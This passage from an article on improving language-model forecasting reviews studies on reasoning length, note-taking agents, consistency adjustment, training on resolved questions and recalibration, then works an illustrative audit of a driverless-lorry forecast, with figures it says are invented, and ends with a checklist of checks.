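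These models are old, and Potash's results suggest that the best current ones handle conditional probabilities much better. Letting a model think longer has worked better than telling it how to think. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. If the amount of reasoning made no difference, that would happen 0.4% of the time with independent pairs, but these pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

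### Research and running notes

Splitting a question into parts seems to work better when the model also researches each part. Bosse and colleagues did this and improved their forecaster's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on questions that resolved within about three months. They describe the gain as a result of extra research effort, so the splitting itself may have contributed little. Separating the two effects would require giving the undivided question the same amount of research.

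*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares an agent that keeps structured notes with an otherwise identical agent that keeps only its search history. After each search, the note-taking agent writes down its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions. On the index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the notes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4 showed no gain.

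Most of the improvement came from market questions, where the prompt included the market price. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without notes and 84.2 with them, while copying the price would have scored 81.5. About half the gain therefore only brought the model up to the score it could have had by copying the price. With notes, separate runs on the same question also agreed much more closely, perhaps because the agent stayed nearer the price. On questions generated from data series, which had no price, the notes added 0.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and nothing for the other two models. This result is more relevant to long-horizon technology questions, which rarely have a reliable market price.

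The same study tested explicit Bayesian updating, in which the model estimated how strongly each piece of evidence favored yes or no and a formula used those estimates to update the probability. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability freely.

### Making related forecasts consistent

Coherence checks find contradictions but don't show which forecast to change. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now 5 points too high, while the second is still 15 points too high. The pair is closer to the truth overall, but the sum of the squared errors falls only from 0.04 to 0.025.

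Yuan and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by using the rationales behind them. For each question, one model writes related questions, such as one about the opposite event or a narrower version of the original. GPT-5.1 researches and forecasts each separately. A smaller model, trained on questions that had already resolved, then reads all the forecasts and rationales and revises the probabilities.

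On 1,587 test questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares the method with alternatives and with versions missing one of its parts. Negative numbers are better. The last column covers groups of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
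| Training without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs on the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No rationales | −2.7% | −82% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest consistent adjustment | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Recalibration with a fixed formula | +1.7% | +28% |

The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from consistency. The method was about as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency, or without any related questions. When GPT-5.1 made the forecasts perfectly consistent, they became less accurate. The rationales mattered much more, which suggests that the trained model learned which arguments deserved more weight. But the full method's lead over a plain average of ten runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

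This method can immediately remove contradictions from forecasts on a ten-year question, but the model that revises those forecasts has to learn from outcomes. If it learns from questions that resolve in weeks, it may not be able to identify good arguments about 2036.

### Training on outcomes

Training can change both how a model reasons and how it uses numbers. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model wrote eight responses to each question, each with a rationale and a forecast. Training scored only the forecasts, not the rationales, and made the model more likely to produce the responses that scored above the average of the eight.

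Training with the Brier score as the reward improved the Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1648 on 965 other questions. Part of this gain came from learning that most events in questions of this kind don't happen within 90 days. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, and only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes.

A second measure suggests that training did more than lower the model's probabilities. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the original model gave the higher probability to the event that happened 72.5% of the time, and the trained model did so 75.1% of the time. Recalibrating every forecast with the same formula can't produce this gain, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order. Better use of evidence could produce it, but so could less random variation between runs.

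Turtel and colleagues separate these possibilities with a statistical model that divides a change in Brier score into bias (forecasts too high or too low on average), information and noise. Training with different scoring rules produced models with similar overall scores but different mixtures of the three. Two forecasters with the same Brier score may therefore need different corrections, such as averaging for noisy forecasts or better research for forecasts based on little information.

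### Why a correction for short questions may fail on long ones

Recalibration takes little compute and has often improved forecasts. Metaculus, for example, found a gain of 0.016 for bots on yes-or-no questions. But when Yuan and colleagues applied the formula that Alur and colleagues use, GPT-5.1's forecasts became 1.7% worse. In the study of agents with notes, recalibration did not clearly improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts overall.

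A recalibration formula can fail on questions from only a year later. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) fitted a formula to ForecastBench questions from 2024 and applied it to questions from October 2025. The Brier score worsened from 0.1846 to 0.1882. Using separate formulas for different sources, such as share prices and conflict counts, matched the old questions more closely but worsened the score on the new ones further, to 0.2004. The system followed fixed rules and used no language model in these tests, so the result is about recalibration in general.

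The blogger accelxr notes in *Automated Oracle* that earlier studies disagree about which way language models err. Halawi and colleagues found that models avoided probabilities below 10% or above 90%. In another study, models gave events an average chance of 57%, but only 45% happened. Pratt and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 had a Brier score of 0.050 on events that didn't happen and 0.341 on those that did. This gap alone doesn't prove a bias toward "no", as accelxr calls it, because a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 25% chance would score 0.06 on events that didn't happen and 0.56 on those that did.

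Recalibration could increase the main error on long-horizon technology questions. Suppose a model expects too little change from the present and gives an invention a 20% chance when the evidence supports 40%. If recalibration lowers the forecast to 8%, the error grows from 20 percentage points to 32.

Frequent refitting can help on short questions. When Wang let the system adjust its rules after each round of outcomes, its average Brier score over 16 rounds was 0.1839, slightly better than the 0.1867 for fixed rules. Someone forecasting ten years ahead has no such rounds to learn from. The fixed rules include a sensible precaution, which stops the system from relying on historical comparisons for horizons above 400 days. But ForecastBench had no outcomes beyond one year for its data-series questions, so its scores can't be used to check whether 400 days is the right limit.

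Averaging forecasts can't remove shared errors, but it is safer than recalibration because it doesn't need to be fitted to past outcomes. The main risk is that adding weak forecasters can make a good group's forecast less accurate. In Metaculus' spring tournament, teams of up to ten top bots performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

### An audit of a driverless lorry forecast

The following audit applies several corrections to one question, using probabilities and fleet figures that are all invented. Suppose a user asks, "Will driverless lorries carry a quarter of US road freight by 2036?" A model answers 6% because it gives each of four steps a 50% chance and multiplies the probabilities.

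1. Lorries can safely drive the main freight routes with nobody on board.
2. Regulators allow this on most of those routes.
3. Driverless lorries become cheaper to run than lorries with drivers.
4. Freight companies use enough of them to carry a quarter of all road freight by the end of 2036.

**Wording.** The user first decides what counts. Suppose the question measures ton-miles (one ton carried one mile) and counts every mile with nobody on board, even if a person drives the lorry at each end of the trip. A forecast limited to lorries that never need a driver would be too narrow. These four steps fit the wording, so the forecast stays at 6%.

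The steps depend on each other, because regulators are more likely to approve lorries that have proved safe, and companies are more likely to invest once the rules are settled. Judging each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 15%.

The 14.7% estimate assumes that AI and robotics advance at an ordinary rate. The user gives a much faster pace a 25% chance and thinks the event would then be 45% likely. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.147 + 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 22%.

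**Adoption.** Suppose driverless lorries go on sale in 2031 and a lorry lasts twelve years. Companies will then replace only half of the fleet by the end of 2036. For a quarter of all lorries to be driverless by then, half of those bought in these six years would have to be driverless. If the driverless share of sales rises evenly from zero, it must reach 100% by the end of 2036.

A lorry that makes no rest stops might carry twice as much freight in a year, and then about 14% of the fleet would be enough. The last step is therefore possible but difficult. The user lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.2 and the figure for the faster pace from 45% to 25%. The forecast falls to 0.75 × 0.049 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 10%.

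The final answer is only four points above the original because the errors had partly canceled each other out. The next table shows the answers after only some of the corrections.

| Corrections made | Forecast | Distance from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4 points |
| Dependent steps | 15% | 5 points |
| Change of pace | 16% | 6 points |
| Adoption | 2.5% | 7 points |
| Dependent steps and change of pace | 22% | 12 points |
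| Dependent steps and adoption | 5% | 5 points |
| Change of pace and adoption | 8% | 2 points |
| All three | 10% | 0 |

Five of the six partial audits leave the forecast further from 10% than no audit would. For example, someone who had read only about the multiple stage fallacy would correct a real mistake but make the forecast worse by raising it to 15%.

The 10% follows from the user's own beliefs and shouldn't be taken as the true probability. More than six of the ten percentage points come from the faster pace, which is the hardest part to estimate. The forecast would be 7% if the chance of that pace were 10%, and 13% if it were 40%. Applying the recalibration formula at the end would turn 10% into 2% and cancel most of the effect of the earlier steps.

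### A list of checks

The audit suggests a list of checks for any long-horizon technology forecast. All the test results in the table come from short-horizon questions.

| Check | Support |
|---|---|
| Before forecasting, ask which borderline outcomes count as yes | Argument, based on real forecasts that narrowed the question |
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases ended in yes | Tested, with a small and uncertain gain |
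| Research each part of the question separately | Tested, with a gain of 0.009 in Brier score |
| Judge each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded | Probability theory requires it, but related prompts didn't help older models |
| Ask about two deadlines and compare the implied yearly chances | Argument; a prompt to split the forecast into periods had no clear effect |
| Give a change of pace its own probability | Argument |
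| Work out how quickly users could replace what they already own | Argument |
| Repeat the forecast in fresh conversations and average | Tested, with a 6.6% better Brier score for GPT-5.1 |
| Don't apply a recalibration formula fitted to short questions | Partly tested, since one formula failed after a year |

The wording check should come first because it can change every later number. Putting the whole list into one prompt is probably a mistake. When Schoenegger and colleagues combined all their most promising instructions, the Brier score improved by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. Asking the questions separately also lets a person see which answer changed the forecast.

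If users record the probability before and after each check, they can later use the outcomes to tell which checks improve forecasts and which only make them look more careful.
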